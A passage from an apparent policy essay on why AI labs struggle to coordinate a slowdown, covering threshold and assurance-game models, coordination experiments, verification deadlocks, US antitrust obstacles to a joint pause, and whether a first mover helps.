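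The two crowds are almost identical, but newspapers would describe the first as a mob and the second as peaceful citizens with one troublemaker among them. As Granovetter argues, studying only how people come to have their preferences can't explain the difference. One also has to know how the thresholds are distributed.

In a large group, let F(x) be the share of members with thresholds at or below x. If a share x has already joined and F(x) is greater than x, more people want to join than have joined, and participation grows. It stops growing where F(x) = x. There can be several such points, such as a stable one at low participation, another at high participation, and a tipping point between them below which participation falls back. The economist Thomas Schelling worked on the same idea in the 1970s. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, his main finding was that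 a group may have more than one equilibrium, and his model also applies to jaywalking, applause, bank runs and attendance at faculty seminars.

In the three-lab example, every lab has a threshold of 2, so nobody starts. Six labs with thresholds from 0 to 5 would all join if each could see who had already joined. But if the lab with threshold 1 became slightly more cautious and wanted two others to join first, only the lab with threshold 0 would join. Four of the five labs that stayed out would have exactly the same preferences as before, though an observer might conclude that only one lab cared about safety. A stalled scheme is therefore weak evidence about what its potential members want.

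Persuading the most reluctant lab may therefore be a waste of effort. The lab to persuade is the one whose threshold leaves a gap in the sequence, and it could be quite a willing one. But labs care about who has joined as well as how many, so a lab worried about Google would get little reassurance from two small developers joining.

### The same words from a free rider

If doubt is the problem, the labs may not be able to solve it by telling each other that they are willing. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect anyone's payoff. In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann explained why cheap talk might not help even when the players' interests seem to coincide.

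In his example, two players get 9 each if both cooperate and 7 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 8. Suppose one player says beforehand, "I'll cooperate." A player who means it wants to be believed, but so does a player who intends to defect, because a defector gets 8 if the other cooperates and only 7 otherwise. The player would say the same thing in either case, so the other learns nothing from it.

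In both versions of the three-lab example, even a lab that plans to stay out gains if both rivals join, so it has a reason to announce that it will join if they do.

Aumann's argument may be too pessimistic about assurance labs. If such a lab expects its rivals to believe its promise to join and to join themselves, its own best choice is to join, so it has no reason to plan a betrayal. Game theorists call such a promise self-committing. It is not self-signalling, because the lab would want its rivals to believe the promise even if it were false. Experimental tests of Aumann's point have been inconclusive, but in other coordination experiments, messages sent before play have often helped even though they had no direct effect on payoffs. Talk seems to work reasonably well among players who already know they are in an assurance game.

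Labs can't be sure that they would all join if the others did. A lab that prefers to free-ride can also say "we will join if our rivals do", but it would have no incentive to keep its word once they joined. The labs' behaviour so far doesn't reveal which preference they have, since "nobody joins" is an equilibrium in either case.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, argues that AI governance is a free-rider game. He notes that voluntary pauses haven't happened and that development is speeding up despite researchers' warnings. But labs in an assurance game would also race if they doubted each other enough. His other main evidence is the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. Armies already at war have much less reason to prefer mutual restraint than companies competing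 for customers. He also counts bank runs as free-rider games, but in the standard model, depositors do best to leave their money in the bank if everyone else does, which is closer to an assurance game. Slowing down AI development may still be a free-rider game, but Dasdan's evidence doesn't establish that.

An expensive gesture wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose a lab could spend money to convince its rivals, who would then join. An assurance lab would go from 0 to 3 and a free rider from 0 to 5, so the free rider would be willing to spend more on looking sincere. To tell them apart, outsiders need evidence that a free rider would find harder to provide. They could look at the following:

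- What the lab did the last time one of its conditions came true. A lab that joined, and stayed in after public attention had moved on, has shown more than any statement could.
- Who decides whether the condition has been met. A free rider wants to keep that decision for itself, because it will need an excuse. An assurance lab has little to lose by naming the rivals, the date and an outside judge in advance.
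- What the lab plans to do on the day its rivals slow down. If it has reserved extra computing power for that period, it is probably preparing to overtake them. Employees and embedded evaluators may be able to see such plans.
- Whether it has made preparations that are useful only to a member, such as secure systems for outside evaluators. This is weaker evidence, since a free rider might pay for them as part of the disguise.

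An assurance lab can easily accept a penalty for staying out, because it never expects to incur it. But a free rider might accept one too if the alternative is no scheme at all, since universal membership gives it a payoff of 3 instead of 0. Accepting the penalty therefore wouldn't reveal which kind of lab it was, but the other labs wouldn't need to know if the penalty were large enough to make either kind join.

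### When students play the assurance game

The calculations above assume that labs weigh probabilities correctly. *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the classic experiment on how people actually behave, and Crawford describes the experiment's design and results in detail.

Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an "effort" from 1 to 7, without talking to each other. Each player earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30. A player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned only $0.10, while choosing 1 paid $0.70 whatever the others did. After each round, the experimenters announced the group's lowest effort and the players chose again.

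Everyone choosing the same effort is an equilibrium at each of the seven levels, and everyone prefers the equilibrium at 7. For a player who considers only 7 and 1, choosing 7 is better if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. That requires being more than 50% sure of a single partner, but about 95% sure of each of the other 15 players in a group of 16.

The experimenters also changed the group size and the cost of effort:

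| Who played together | Cost per unit of effort | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 players | $0.10 | 72% reached the lowest effort within 10 rounds |
| The same group, with free effort | $0.00 | 84% chose the highest effort at first, and 96% by the fifth round |
| The same group, with the cost restored | $0.10 | 84% reached the lowest effort within 5 rounds |
| Fixed pairs | $0.10 | 90% reached the highest effort within 7 rounds |
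| Pairs reshuffled every round | $0.10 | No clear trend |

In the large groups, choices were widely scattered at first but quickly fell towards the lowest effort. Misunderstanding can't explain this, because the same students almost unanimously chose the highest effort, 7, when it carried no risk. Once effort cost money again, most immediately chose the lowest level, even though they had just seen nearly everyone choose 7. If labs behaved similarly, a temporary subsidy would get them to join, but they might leave when it ended.

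Fixed pairs did well, and Crawford suggests that these players were trying to influence their partner's later choices, which makes little sense when partners change every round. The contrast is encouraging for AI, since frontier labs face the same few rivals year after year.

In a related experiment with groups of nine, the payoff depended on the group's median effort instead of its lowest, so a single cautious player could no longer hold the whole group back. The groups nearly always settled at their first-round median. A scheme that needs only most labs to take part might behave the same way, which would make its first few members unusually important.

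Other researchers have repeated the large-group result. Crawford cites similar findings from Isaac and colleagues in 1989 and says that informal classroom versions easily reproduce the pattern. But later experimenters have got large groups to coordinate on high effort by building them up slowly from pairs, and some specialists now think that coordination failure is the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. The original result seems solid for large groups of strangers who start all at once, can't talk, and depend on their least cooperative member, but it is less clear how well it applies to other groups.

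### How many people cooperate only if others do?

In the Texas experiment, a player who trusted the others earned most by cooperating. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) tested a harder case, a game in which a player earned most by free-riding whatever the others did.

Forty-four Zurich undergraduates played in 11 groups of four. Each student had 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project, and each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. Contributing a token produced 1.6 tokens for the group but left its owner 0.6 tokens worse off. If all four contributed everything, each ended with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributed. A student who kept everything while the other three contributed everything ended with 44.

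The students first chose an unconditional contribution. Then each filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. In each group, the experimenters picked one student at random and used that student's table to set their contribution, based on what the other three had contributed. Because the experimenters enforced these conditional promises with real money, the tables are much better evidence than public statements. The students also played only once, so they had no reputation to build.

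Half of the participants (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen, about 30%, were free riders who entered zero in every row. Another six matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, and the remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

For the conditional cooperators, a game whose money payoffs rewarded free riding had become something like an assurance game, presumably because they cared about fairness as well as tokens. So we can't tell which game the AI labs are in from their profits alone. The game also depends on what the people who run the labs value and how far their investors let them act on those values.

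But most conditional cooperators gave less than the people they were responding to. Only four matched the others exactly, and only 11.9% of entries in the conditional cooperators' tables were higher than the contribution they were answering. Fischbacher and colleagues think this could explain why contributions decline in almost all repeated public goods experiments. If everyone gives slightly less than the others gave last time, contributions fall each round, and free riders speed up the decline. Pacing is open to the same problem because it is a matter of degree. A lab could answer a rival's six-week delay with a five-week delay and sincerely believe that it had reciprocated.

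These proportions would also be too low for the three-lab example. If 30% of potential members are free riders, the chance is just under half that neither of two randomly chosen rivals is a free rider, well short of the two-thirds that an assurance lab needs. So a group could be right not to start even if most of its members are willing.

The sample was small, but the paper reports that a comparable experiment by Axel Ockenfels gave similar results, and that the students in its own experiment filled in almost identical tables when asked again afterwards. Many later laboratory and field studies have also found people who cooperate provided others do.

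### From students to companies and states

These results can't be used to estimate what share of AI companies are free riders. The 50% and 30% figures describe anonymous undergraduates in Zurich who each had 20 tokens. A chief executive answers to a board and investors, and a head of state has to consider generals and voters, so it would be a mistake to apply the figures to Google or the Chinese government.

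The experiments are more useful for showing that uncertainty about what others will do can be enough to cause a stalemate. The Texas students had no conflicting interests, no secret payoffs and no difficulty understanding the game, yet the large groups still failed. Companies and states face the same uncertainty and have several more reasons to distrust each other, so they can't assume that a shared interest in a scheme will be enough to start it.

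The labs have some advantages over the Texas students. There are only a few labs, they know each other well, and they can talk, within the limits of antitrust law. But the students risked little by trying to cooperate, because a failed attempt cost them 60 cents and another round followed a minute later. A lab that slowed down when the others didn't might lose a lead that had taken years to build, and it might not get another chance.

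## What happens when each side waits for something the other must supply?

Even if each lab were certain that its rivals would join, the scheme could still fail to start because of a circular precondition, or catch-22. This happens when the scheme needs something that doesn't exist yet, such as a tool for verifying a slowdown, and whoever could build it is waiting for the labs to join first. Reassuring the labs about their rivals wouldn't solve this problem, because the tool would still be missing.

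A diagram can show every step the scheme needs, with an arrow from each step to whatever it waits for. A step that waits for nothing can happen immediately, followed by the steps that were waiting only for it, and so on. But if the arrows form a loop, each step in the loop waits for another, so none of them can happen, and neither can any step that waits for them.

If no steps depend on each other in a loop, willing parties can always start somewhere. A step can go ahead unless it depends on another that hasn't happened yet. If the list of steps is finite, following these dependencies must lead either to a step that can go ahead or back to a step already passed, which would be a loop.

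Willingness therefore doesn't help when each party is waiting for something another must supply. Either an outsider has to supply one of those things, or one of the parties has to discover that it doesn't need what it is waiting for. For example, a company might say it is waiting for an Act of Congress when a letter from a regulator would do.

### Deadlocked computers and empty marketplaces

Computer scientists ran into this problem when several programs began sharing one machine. One program holds the printer and waits for the tape drive, while another holds the tape drive and waits for the printer, so neither can finish. *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, 1971) identified four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock to occur, so removing any one prevents it.

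| Condition | In a computer | In an oversight scheme | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual exclusion | Only one program can use the printer at a time | Only one body can supply a particular link | Find a second supplier |
| Hold and wait | A program keeps the printer while it waits for the tape drive | A lab withholds its commitment, and a funder its money, until the other moves | Exchange everything at once, or in small stages |
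| No preemption | Nobody can take the printer away from a program | Nobody can force a lab to join | Pass a law |
| Circular wait | Each program waits for what the other holds | A slowdown waits for tools, and the tools wait for an agreement to slow down | Fix the order of the steps in advance |

Mutual exclusion fits least well, since two labs can use the same verification tool without getting in each other's way. Another difference is that an operating system can cancel one program and give its printer to another. Congress could do something similar to American labs, but nobody has that power over both the United States and China. A lab might also pretend to be waiting, which a program never does.

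Economists know a milder version as the chicken-and-egg problem. Caillaud and Jullien (2003), in *Chicken & Egg*, studied competing matchmakers, such as websites that connect buyers and sellers. Neither buyers nor sellers will use a site unless the other side is there. One solution, "divide and conquer", is to pay one side to come and recover the money from the other. Suppose a visit takes time and trouble that each buyer values at 1. A site that pays buyers 2 will attract them whatever the sellers do. If each seller then gains 5 from having buyers there, the site can charge sellers 4 and make a profit.

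An empty marketplace is easier to escape than a deadlock because a change in expectations is enough to fill it. If buyers and sellers all believed that the others were coming, they would all come. Changing expectations can't end a deadlock, because each side still needs something that the other hasn't supplied. AI oversight involves both kinds of waiting. A company could build a verification tool in the hope that an agreement will follow, but a regulator can't approve a plan that nobody has written.

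### Who pays for verification before there is anything to verify?

In June, Anthropic offered to slow down, but only if developers could check on each other. The tools for doing so have few buyers until someone agrees to slow down.

Suppose the scheme in the three-lab example also needs a tool that costs 6 to build. The labs would gain 9 between them if all three joined, so the tool is worth building. But a lab that paid for it alone would spend 6 to gain 3. If they split the cost, each would pay 2 now to gain 3 later, which is worthwhile only if the scheme is more than two-thirds likely to go ahead. If each lab puts the chance at one half, none will pay, and the scheme can't start without the tool.

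The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wanted the tools for pacing AI development built before anyone had agreed to use them. They wrote that society may need the option to buy time, but that "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They appealed to Washington and didn't ask any company to slow down. In an interview for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the signatories he had talked to didn't want a pause but did want to be able to have one.

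The letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, 267 of them anonymous, and Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon, but xAI was conspicuously absent. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi relayed a count showing that about 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed by the first evening, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's, including DeepMind. These percentages are rough because the staff totals came from LinkedIn. Most employees at every lab had not signed, but the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people.

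thezvi credits the letter's breadth to the distinction between preparing to slow down and actually doing so. That let people with very different views sign it. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while his colleague Dean Ball said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI could wipe out humanity, complained that the wording played down the danger. The vagueness also has a practical drawback, because a government that paid for the tools would still not know when the labs would agree to use them.

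OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its language, as Axios reported. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Neither company offered money or a date with its endorsement, so progress on the tools now depended on the US government.

By December, the letter seems to have produced more political activity than engineering. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill called the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement. Such a law would create customers for some verification tools even without an agreement to slow down. However, Trahan's Republican co-author had not accepted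 the changes.

New public money for the tools themselves is harder to identify. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September are probably the closest thing to a working system, though they depend on people's access to a company, not on technical instruments. After an unrelated scandal over exports to China, the chipmaker Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. This would also be useful for checking an international slowdown, which would require knowing where the chips were.

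### Why antitrust law treats a joint pause differently

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A lab that pauses alone has made no agreement, but two labs that promise each other they will pause have agreed to limit what they produce.

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a joint pause could fall into this category because it is, in form, an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products.

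Courts might not accept safety as a defence even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act rests on the assumption that competition produces better results. Felstead allows that a court might be more sympathetic to arguments about catastrophic risks from AI. But a lab's lawyers would also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and lawsuits from state attorneys general, who don't have to follow federal enforcement policy.

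The antitrust risk also depends on how the labs design the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the other labs, which then pause work on similar models until the problem is under control. Felstead sees little antitrust risk if each lab decides for itself whether to pause, but considers a formal agreement much riskier. An intermediate version, with each lab signing a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend, although one lab's failed test would still hold back its competitors' products.

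The labs need verification before they will trust each other to slow down. But notification, verification and penalties for cheating would also help an antitrust plaintiff prove that an agreement existed, and better verification would give the plaintiff more evidence.

Some lawyers are less worried. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and promote competition. He thinks the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects these agreements, because it allows competitors to accept a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the labs have hurt their own case by talking about slowing down instead of emphasising joint safety protocols, which would have delayed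 releases only as a side effect. Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes an agreement to slow down from joint investment in safety research by labs that each set their own timetable.

### What can the authorities approve?

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, identifies existing protections that could cover some safety work. One is the Justice Department's business review procedure, which lets a company ask how the department would apply antitrust law to a specific proposal. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a new protection, a narrow exemption for sharing information about serious AI threats. Bloomberg reported that lawmakers had added the exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

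| Route | What it offers | Would it protect a joint pause? |
|---|---|---|
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule-of-reason treatment and no triple damages for qualifying joint research | No, it excludes agreements that restrict output |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats | No |
| Banks–Schiff proposal | An exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and data theft by Chinese companies | No |
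| Business review | The Justice Department's view of one specific proposal | Only partly, since states and private plaintiffs could still sue |
| A law requiring labs to pause | A legal duty in place of an agreement | Largely, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

Congress was still working on the defence bill on 1 December, so the Banks–Schiff exemption was not yet law. General guidance was also missing because the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, had withdrawn their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They opened an inquiry into a replacement in February 2026 and stopped taking comments in May, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In September the Justice Department was reportedly still considering guidance on AI safety.

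That leaves the business review, where the legal loop appears. Labs are reluctant to design a joint pause before they know it is legal, and the department can't assess a pause that nobody has designed. But its antitrust chief, Stanley Woodward, has said that anyone from a frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

This loop looks easier to break than the one over verification. Asking whether a pause would be legal doesn't commit anyone to pausing, and one lab could draft a proposal without first negotiating it with its rivals. The companies seem to have asked for more than that. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question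 AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's own request as narrow. A narrow request would be easier for a regulator to assess if it came with an actual plan.

American approval wouldn't be enough abroad either. Constantin (2026) points out in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Europe has no equivalent body that the companies could ask for a waiver.

### Would pacing create a cartel?

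Clubic reported that David Sacks accused Anthropic and OpenAI of forming a duopoly and using the exemption request as a pretext for a cartel. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, also call the request a ruse. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from challengers.

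The worry is reasonable, because a joint slowdown could help the leading companies stay ahead, and companies have abused this kind of cooperation before. European carmakers worked together on emissions-reducing technology, then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about $1 billion. AI labs that wrote a common safety standard could likewise agree, perhaps tacitly, not to exceed it.

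Many critics of an antitrust exemption don't object to cooperation on safety. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, says legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that the companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts on a panel opposed an exemption but thought official guidance would be useful. The panel was small and anonymous, but its answers are consistent with what officials from both parties have said.

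This argument is convincing for joint testing and incident reports, but much less so for a joint pause, whose whole purpose is to restrict output. The Chamber asked its experts about a coordinated slowdown, and they disagreed. One thought that weighing safety against lost competition was beyond the agencies' remit and possibly contrary to the *Professional Engineers* decision. If that is right, guidance alone may not be enough, and labs that want to pause together would need help from Congress.

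### Ways to cut a loop

An outside funder can break the verification loop by paying for the tools without waiting for an agreement. In the three-lab example, a government that spent 6 on the tool would enable a scheme worth 9 to the labs, plus whatever the public gained from greater safety. Unlike the owner of a marketplace, the government might never get its money back. The funder would also have to be an outsider everyone trusted. China might reasonably suspect a monitoring system designed by the US government alone, which is a good reason for the international effort the letter's signatories requested. Ball thinks the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

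Legal documents, like tools, can be prepared before anyone agrees to use them. Lawyers could write a complete model agreement, including its triggers, auditor and end date, and ask the Justice Department for its view before any lab had decided to sign. A lab could still refuse, but it could no longer give the lack of an agreement as its reason.

Provisional permission would suit an authority that can't judge a scheme until it has seen one operate. Felstead suggests amending the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to allow restrictions on output that are demonstrably linked to reducing risk, under a transparent process with a time limit and a review. One of the Chamber's experts preferred guidance to legislation because agencies can withdraw guidance more easily. That flexibility is less attractive to a lab because it would want protection from later lawsuits over anything it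 did while the permission lasted.

The easiest solution is to drop a condition that was never necessary. In September, Altman said companies should start work on safety without waiting for an "anti-trust exemption or legislation", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. He said OpenAI now prepares a safety case, a reasoned argument that a step is safe enough to take, before any major reinforcement learning run that it expects to make its models much more capable. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and didn't think they needed a waiver.

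Those talks appear to have been about cooperating on safety, not slowing down together, so Altman and Lehane haven't shown that a joint pause would be legal. Altman said international coordination would need government support. But a lab can write a safety case, admit evaluators and delay its own training run without an exemption, while lawyers work out whether a joint pause would be legal.

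## Does it help if one actor moves first?

So far the three labs have decided at the same time, each guessing what the others would do. A lab can also move first in public and let its rivals respond, as Anthropic did when it delayed its training run. Under some conditions, this is enough to start the scheme, even though a lab that joins alone loses 4.

### Working backwards from the last lab

Suppose lab A decides first, then lab B, then lab C. Each lab sees the earlier decisions, and none can reverse its own. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction. They work out what the last player would do in every situation it could face, then what the player before it would do knowing that, and continue back to the start.

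In the assurance version, C joins if A and B have both joined, because it prefers 3 to 1. Otherwise it stays out, because joining would give it −4. B can predict this, so if A has joined, B expects 3 from joining, since C will follow, and 0 from staying out, since C will then stay out too. So B joins, and A, which can predict both responses, joins as well. When the labs chose simultaneously, they could also get stuck with nobody joining, but now A can prevent that by itself.

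The free-rider version ends differently. If A and B have joined, C stays out and gets 5. That would leave B with −4, so B stays out even if A has joined. A foresees this and stays out too.

Only C's preferences matter here. If A and B are free riders and C has assurance preferences, all three labs join, although A and B would have stayed out of a simultaneous scheme. A free rider gets 5 only if it stays out while both rivals join, but C never joins unless A and B already have. B would therefore get 0 by staying out, so it joins and gets 3. The same reasoning applies to A. But if A and B have assurance preferences and C is the free rider, no lab joins.

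In this model, only the last lab to decide can free-ride. The least trusted labs should therefore go first, and the most safety-minded lab, which people usually expect to lead, is more useful at the end. In practice nobody can set the order, and a free rider will try to be last. If every lab waits to decide after its rivals, the stalemate returns.

The argument also assumes that joining is irrevocable. If A wanted to free-ride and could leave later, it would join, wait for C to join, then leave and collect 5. C would expect this and wouldn't join. Most steps by AI companies are easy to undo. A lab can't recover six weeks it has already given up, but the delay doesn't oblige it to wait again, and a company that admits embedded evaluators, as Anthropic promised to do in September, can later end their access.

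### How confident must the first lab be?

A and B may not know whether C has assurance preferences. Let r be the probability that it does. If A joins, it gets 3 with probability r and −4 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 3r − 4(1 − r). If A stays out, the scheme never starts and A gets 0. Joining is therefore better when r > 4/7, or about 57%.

That condition is easier to satisfy than the one in the simultaneous game, where a lab had to be more than two-thirds sure that both rivals would join. If 30% of potential members are free riders, roughly the share among the Zurich students, a simultaneous scheme fails. In the sequential game, A needs only C to be willing, which has a 70% chance, so A joins and gets an average payoff of 0.9.

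A has to trust B's judgement, because B makes the same calculation before deciding. If A thinks B is 70% likely to agree and C is then 80% likely to follow, it puts the chance of full membership at 56%, which is just too low.

Suppose instead that, after A joins in the assurance version, B and C decide simultaneously rather than one by one. If B expects C to join with probability q, joining is worth 3q − 4(1 − q) and staying out is worth q, so B needs q to be above two-thirds. Without A's move, B would have needed to be about 82% sure that each of its two rivals would join. A's move makes joining easier, but B and C could still both stay out and leave A with a payoff of −4.

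AI labs probably don't act in a fixed order. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday in September. Each lab could see what the others had said, but none had a set turn, and an endorsement is easy to abandon.

### When a first move makes others do less

By contrast, the economist Hal Varian's *Sequential Contributions to Public Goods* (1994) presents a model in which people provide no more of a shared good in total, and sometimes less, when they contribute one after another than when they contribute at the same time.

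Suppose two labs can pay for shared safety testing, which costs 1 per unit. On its own, lab A would buy 10 units and lab B would buy 8. If they choose simultaneously, A buys 10 and B buys none, because B already has more than it would pay for. If A chooses first and can't add more later, it buys nothing, B buys 8, and A gets 8 units for free instead of paying for 10. Total testing falls by a fifth. If B chooses first, it buys nothing and A buys 10, so the total is the same as when they choose simultaneously. Varian also found that if the two could bid for the right to go first, the one who valued the good least would win, because going first is a chance to make the other pay.

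Going first helps when one actor's contribution makes it more worthwhile for others to contribute. In Varian's model, the contributions are substitutes, so the more one person gives, the less the others want to give. In the three-lab example they are complements, because a lab gains from joining only if its rivals join too.

AI safety measures include both substitutes and complements. If a lab publishes its safety research, a rival can read it and spend less on its own, which is close to Varian's case. Admitting evaluators looks more like a complement, since a rival can more safely promise something in return if the lab can show that it keeps its promises. Slowing down is harder to classify. When one lab slows, the danger to everybody falls a little, so its rivals have slightly less reason to slow. They also get closer to the prize for overtaking it. In the contest model of *Prizes, Shared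 Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, rivals do slow in response, but by less than the first lab.

### Small steps

A lab that fears losing 4 could begin by risking less. Thomas Schelling suggested in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that parties who don't trust each other should divide a large exchange into many small ones, so that each can test the other's good faith without risking much.

The free-rider version can be split into ten stages, each with a tenth of the payoffs. If everyone stops cooperating as soon as one lab stays out, a lab that cheats in the first stage gets 0.5 instead of 0.3 but gives up 0.3 in each of the nine later stages, or 2.7 in total. A lab that trusts the wrong rivals loses only 0.4 before it finds out.

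But a free rider will cheat in the tenth and last stage, because it has no later cooperation to lose. If everybody expects that, nobody joins in the tenth stage, so cheating in the ninth has no consequences either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier stage, so nobody joins at all. Small steps can work among free riders only if nobody knows which stage is last. If each stage has a probability d of leading to another, joining every time is worth 0.3/(1 − d) on average, compared with 0.5 for cheating once. Joining is at least as good if d is 0.4 or more.

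Labs may not expect the game to continue. A lab that expects the next model to decide the race through recursive self-improvement is effectively playing the last round. If that is right, labs should start exchanging small steps well before any of them thinks the race is almost over.

Another difficulty is that some projects are worth little until they are complete. In *Joint Projects without Commitment* (1991), Anat Admati and Motty Perry studied two partners who take turns contributing to a project that pays nothing until it is finished, and who can't recover what they have spent. The partners may contribute in small steps, but they fail to finish some projects whose value to them would have exceeded the cost.

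Suppose a verification tool costs 6 and is worth 4 to each of two labs. Once lab A has spent 3, either lab would gain by finishing the tool alone, since the remaining cost of 3 is less than the 4 it would get. But lab B knows that A would also be willing to finish it, so B has a reason to wait. A may never begin, because it foresees that it could end up paying 6 for a tool worth 4 to it.

Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews were more optimistic in *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (2000). In their model, people can contribute in any round, they see only the running total, and a partly finished project can be useful. If there are enough rounds and people are patient, they can complete, or nearly complete, projects that would fail in a single round, because anyone who falls behind gives the others a reason to stop contributing. This favours AI schemes that are useful from the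 first day. An evaluator inside one company can find problems there even if no other company admits one, but a system for verifying a worldwide slowdown does very little until it covers most of the world's large data centres.

In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a Cold War strategy of gradual concessions. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule without waiting for a promise, and invites the other side to respond. It picks concessions that the other side can check and that leave its own defences intact. It continues for a while even without a response, offers more if the other side reciprocates, and resists if the other side takes advantage. The opening step is therefore unconditional, but the larger steps depend on the other side's response.

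Nuclear testing offers one example of success and one of failure. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had signed a treaty banning such tests. It is hard to tell how much Kennedy's pledge contributed, because he announced in the same speech that the three governments had agreed to hold talks. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped all its nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev extended the halt several times, but the United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed its tests in February 1987.

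The Soviet Union risked little if its halt failed, because its existing warheads deterred an attack just as well during the halt. An AI company has no comparable protection, because its best model may be out of date within months and its customers can switch to a competitor.

### Do people follow a good example?

Experiments suggest that a leader can raise cooperation, but usually not by enough to solve the problem. In *Leading by Example with and without Exclusion Power in Voluntary Contribution Experiments* (2007), Werner Güth, Vittoria Levati and colleagues used groups of four in a contribution game much like the Zurich one, except that one member contributed first and the other three could see how much. Groups with a leader contributed more than groups without one. The increase was largest when the leader could exclude other members, a power no AI company has over its competitors. When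 groups could choose whether to have a leader, only a minority managed to install one, even though groups with leaders did much better.

Erling Moxnes and Eline van der Heijden tested a situation closer to an AI race in *The Effect of Leadership in a Public Bad Experiment* (2003), where people profited from an activity that harmed the whole group. When a leader set a good example, followers invested 13% less in the harmful activity, and an effect of that size in an AI race would slow rivals but not stop them.

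Moving first can also help by conveying information. Jan Potters, Martin Sefton and Lise Vesterlund examined this in *Leading-by-Example and Signaling in Voluntary Contribution Games* (2007). Two players each decided whether to give up 1 unit, and each unit given up returned the same amount to both players. That amount was equally likely to be 0, 0.75 or 1.5, and in one version only the first player knew which.

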